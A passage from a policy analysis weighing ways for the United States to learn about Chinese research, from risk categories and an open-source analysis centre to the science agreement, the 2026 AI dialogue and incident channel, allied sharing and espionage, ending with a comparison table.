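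The other boundary fields include quantum science, semiconductors, synthetic biology and all of "applied sciences", where China has a large lead. Until the experts finish, the scheme would therefore close several of the fields Americans most need to see. Wagner and Simon call the scheme a working hypothesis and expect the categories to change.

Lists of this kind also go out of date. The Defense Department used to keep a long list of militarily critical technologies, which the Government Accountability Office found in 2006 to be "of limited value" and mostly outdated. According to the Quincy brief, nobody has meaningfully updated it since. In November 2025 the department cut a separate list of critical technology areas from 14 to six. Wagner and Simon propose yearly reviews and a way for scientists to petition for changes, but AI changes a lot in a year.

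Scientists could also evade the categories. The Illinois chemist could describe the battery project as surface chemistry, and a register that records only the general subject would not show that the work was about batteries. The Chinese group could later share what it learned with a military institute, whatever the project's colour.

The House China committee and the White House budget office judge projects mainly by the foreign partner rather than the field. Because the Academy is a state body, the proposed grant rule would bar the chemist from spending grant money on even a green project with it, unless an exemption applied. Universities can adopt the categories voluntarily, but this will not reassure many scientists unless the agencies that investigate scientists accept the categories too.

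### A government centre for open sources

A government can learn more from foreign papers, patents and contract notices without changing any rule on contact. In the CSET paper *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues propose an independent agency for this, similar to the National Science Foundation. It would follow science worldwide and advise on research funding, international partnerships and unwanted technology transfer.

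One proposal is for an American organisation, outside the intelligence agencies, that would collect and analyse open material on foreign science. Its writers argue that the agencies give priority to their secret sources, and that the law governing them makes it hard to share findings with universities, companies and state governments or to compare foreign and American capabilities directly. China has more than 60,000 people doing this work, according to the proposal, and the United States has no equivalent organisation. Anna Puglisi, one of the proposal's four writers, wants tougher terms for Chinese partners, so the idea appeals to both sides of the debate over restrictions.

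The US government has taken smaller steps. In January 2023 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies and universities for software to track rivals' work in AI, quantum computing, semiconductors, biotechnology and supercomputing (Cooper, 2023, *DOD Innovation Unit Requests Commercial Open Source Intelligence Tools*). That June, three senators introduced a bill to create an Office of Global Competition Analysis, and the biotechnology commission was still requesting the office in 2025. In March 2024 the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence published a strategy that called open sources the intelligence "of first resort". CSET had used almost the same phrase to describe China's approach, which it contrasted with the "fragmentary, secrets-based" American one.

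The Pentagon software and the CIA strategy keep the work inside the defence and intelligence agencies, which Chhabra and colleagues wanted to avoid. It is unclear whether Congress has since moved closer to creating an independent centre.

Chhabra and colleagues give no budget, but such a centre would be cheap by federal standards. Five hundred staff at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $125 million a year. The staff would need to read Chinese and understand the science, and the government has few people who can do both.

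The centre would also have to decide how much to publish. Universities and companies would benefit most if it shared its findings widely, but China may close sources after seeing what foreigners learn from them, as it reportedly did in 2023. If the centre kept its findings secret, it would lose its main advantage over the intelligence agencies. It could instead publish conclusions without naming sources, as CSET does with Chinese military documents.

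Even a well-run centre would learn little about unwritten know-how from documents. It could interview American scientists after they visit foreign laboratories, which would help address Puglisi's complaint that what professors learn seldom benefits the country. But Chinese hosts might stop inviting visitors they expected to report to Washington.

### Reciprocity under the Science and Technology Agreement

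The US–China Science and Technology Agreement has given American agencies data that satellites and journals could not easily replace. *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China* (Martina and Brunnstrom, 2024) mentions Chinese data on earthquakes, weather and influenza. Cooperation on influenza helped improve the seasonal vaccine, according to *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS.

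The amended agreement of December 2024 covers much less than the old one. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in a Chinese state magazine, reports that it runs for five years from 27 August 2024 and includes climate, oceanography, geology, and influenza and air quality data. The agreement excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI and semiconductors, and it applies only to work between the two governments, whereas earlier versions explicitly included universities and students.

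The United States asked for this narrower scope and for better access. Each government must now use its "best efforts" to let the other's scientists and equipment in and out promptly, and to give access to relevant places, institutions, data and materials. Neither side "should" arbitrarily detain the other's scientists or stop them from leaving. These commitments are weak, because it is hard to prove that a government did not try its best, and "should" in an international agreement usually expresses a recommendation. A new annex on transparency and reciprocity gives agencies a way to exchange government data if they choose to.

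China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a post on a blog about Chinese intellectual property law, finds other weaknesses in the agreement. The English text makes joint work subject to each country's "laws and regulations", but the Chinese text uses a term for lower-level rules. The post warns that Chinese officials could use this difference to bring back unfavourable terms on who owns joint inventions. The agreement also lacks a system for exchanging information on patents from joint work, which would have helped each government see what the work produced.

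There is little public evidence that the two governments have made much use of the new terms. CSIS wrote in mid-2025 that official scientific cooperation remained "highly constrained". According to China IPR, the press reported in April 2025 that the State Department might close the office that handles bilateral science agreements. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists the results of the September 2026 summit, does not include the science agreement.

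The agreement has support from American business. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Applauds the Extension of the Science and Technology Agreement* (2024) praised the agreement's terms on data and the security of researchers. The narrower scope partly answers the House China committee's objections to renewal, since the agreement no longer covers the technologies that worry the committee most, but the government also most wants to see research on those technologies.

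The proposed grant rule could limit the agreement further. The rule's exemption for work authorised by statute would probably not cover the agreement, which is neither a statute nor a treaty that needed Senate approval. American officials could still meet their Chinese counterparts, but a university scientist who wanted to use a federal grant to join them would probably need a separate exemption.

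### Official talks and warnings about AI

Outsiders can test the AI models that Chinese companies release, but not their unreleased ones. A Chinese government warning about an accident could reveal something about an unreleased model, and American warnings could give China similar information about American models.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that China's statement scheduled the next exchange for November, while the White House said it would take place "by November".

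According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If both governments used the same tests, each would understand the other's results better. But neither has promised to share results, and neither could learn anything about a particular model from the method alone.

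The incident channel had no published rules a week later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The threshold for an alert matters because a government has a reason to keep quiet. If an unreleased Chinese model broke into computers outside the laboratory, Beijing would first have to hear about it from the company. It would then have to decide whether warning Washington was worth revealing what the model can do, and a warning about a more capable model would reveal more.

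Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). To check the pledge, American officials would need to know how Chinese commanders use their AI systems, and nothing announced so far gives them a way to find out. It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November or whether the incident channel has opened. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

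Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The owners of those data centres know how much computing their customers use. If the customers move to Chinese machines, outsiders will probably find the work harder to measure.

Talks take few resources, but they can easily end. At an earlier meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a "mismatch". Tarun Chhabra, who had helped write the proposal for an open-source centre, helped lead the American delegation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva channel did not continue after the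 change of American government in 2025. If the new channel closed in the same way, each government would lose what its officials had learned about whom to call and whom to believe.

### Learning from allies

Chinese scientists still work closely with Europeans, so European scientists may know things about Chinese laboratories that American scientists no longer know. Britain and Australia are also promising sources, because they have many scientific ties with China and already share intelligence with the United States, Canada and New Zealand in the Five Eyes group.

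The information reaches Washington only if the chemist tells a German official, the official recognizes that it matters, and the German government decides to share it. If half of the useful observations were lost at each step, only an eighth would arrive. American analysts also could not easily ask the chemist follow-up questions, and they might mistake two allies repeating the same Chinese announcement for two independent sources.

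In the best-known failure of this kind, German intelligence began in 2000 to give the United States reports from an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq. The Germans would not let American intelligence officers question him. The United States used his story in its case for invading Iraq in 2003, and the CIA did not accept until 2004 that he had invented it. Although Curveball was an informer rather than a scientist describing a colleague's work, the Americans had the same difficulty judging a source they could not meet.

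Allies may also adopt restrictions, sometimes at American urging. Since 2024 Canada has refused federal grants for research on sensitive technologies if anyone on the team is affiliated with certain foreign institutions, many of them Chinese. If Europe did the same, it would close a route by which technology could leak, but Washington would also lose a source of information on China. A government that wanted to learn about foreign research through its allies would have to tolerate some contact abroad that it forbids at home.

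Allies will expect something in return. The US government briefed Britain on the cryptographic weaknesses that American AI companies found, but in June it abruptly cut allied governments off from Anthropic's best models. The proposed grant rule could also drive Americans out of the large research projects where they meet European colleagues who work with China.

### Spies and technical collection

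Agents and intercepted messages can reveal secret military projects, which the other options would not. Few public documents discuss how well spying works on scientific research, and those that do mostly describe its limits. Chhabra and colleagues write that American agencies have concentrated on military affairs and technical collection and paid less attention to emerging technologies and economic competition. In 2005, a presidential commission that investigated the intelligence failures over Iraq wanted the agencies to get more help from outside biologists because the agencies lacked expertise of their own.

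President Biden's October 2022 order on signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and data, allowed agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect national security, not to give American companies a commercial advantage. An agency that learned of a cheaper Chinese process for making batteries might therefore be able to warn the Pentagon but not the American battery makers whose business the process threatened.

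Spying can be very dangerous for human sources. In 2017 the New York Times reported that China had killed or imprisoned up to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. Technical collection is safer, but satellites reveal little about biology or about what the chips in an AI data centre are computing. Breaking into a laboratory's network could reveal much more, but only until the laboratory detected the intrusion.

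The table compares the options, with spies and technical collection in the last row.

| Option | Channel restored | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Joint projects and visits | Expert time, some leakage of technology | Red fields, including most AI and synthetic biology for now |
| Open-source centre | Papers, patents, contract notices | Perhaps $100 million or more a year | Know-how and anything China stops publishing |
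| Science and Technology Agreement | Government data and official visits | American data and access in return | Emerging technologies, universities and companies |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Warnings and testing methods | Little money, but warnings reveal one's own models | Whatever either government prefers to hide |
| Allies | Second-hand accounts of joint work | Favours in return, tolerance of allied contact with China | Details lost on the way, sources Americans cannot question |
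| Espionage and technical collection | Secret projects and intent | High, including risk to agents' lives | Civilian research that nobody thought to target |
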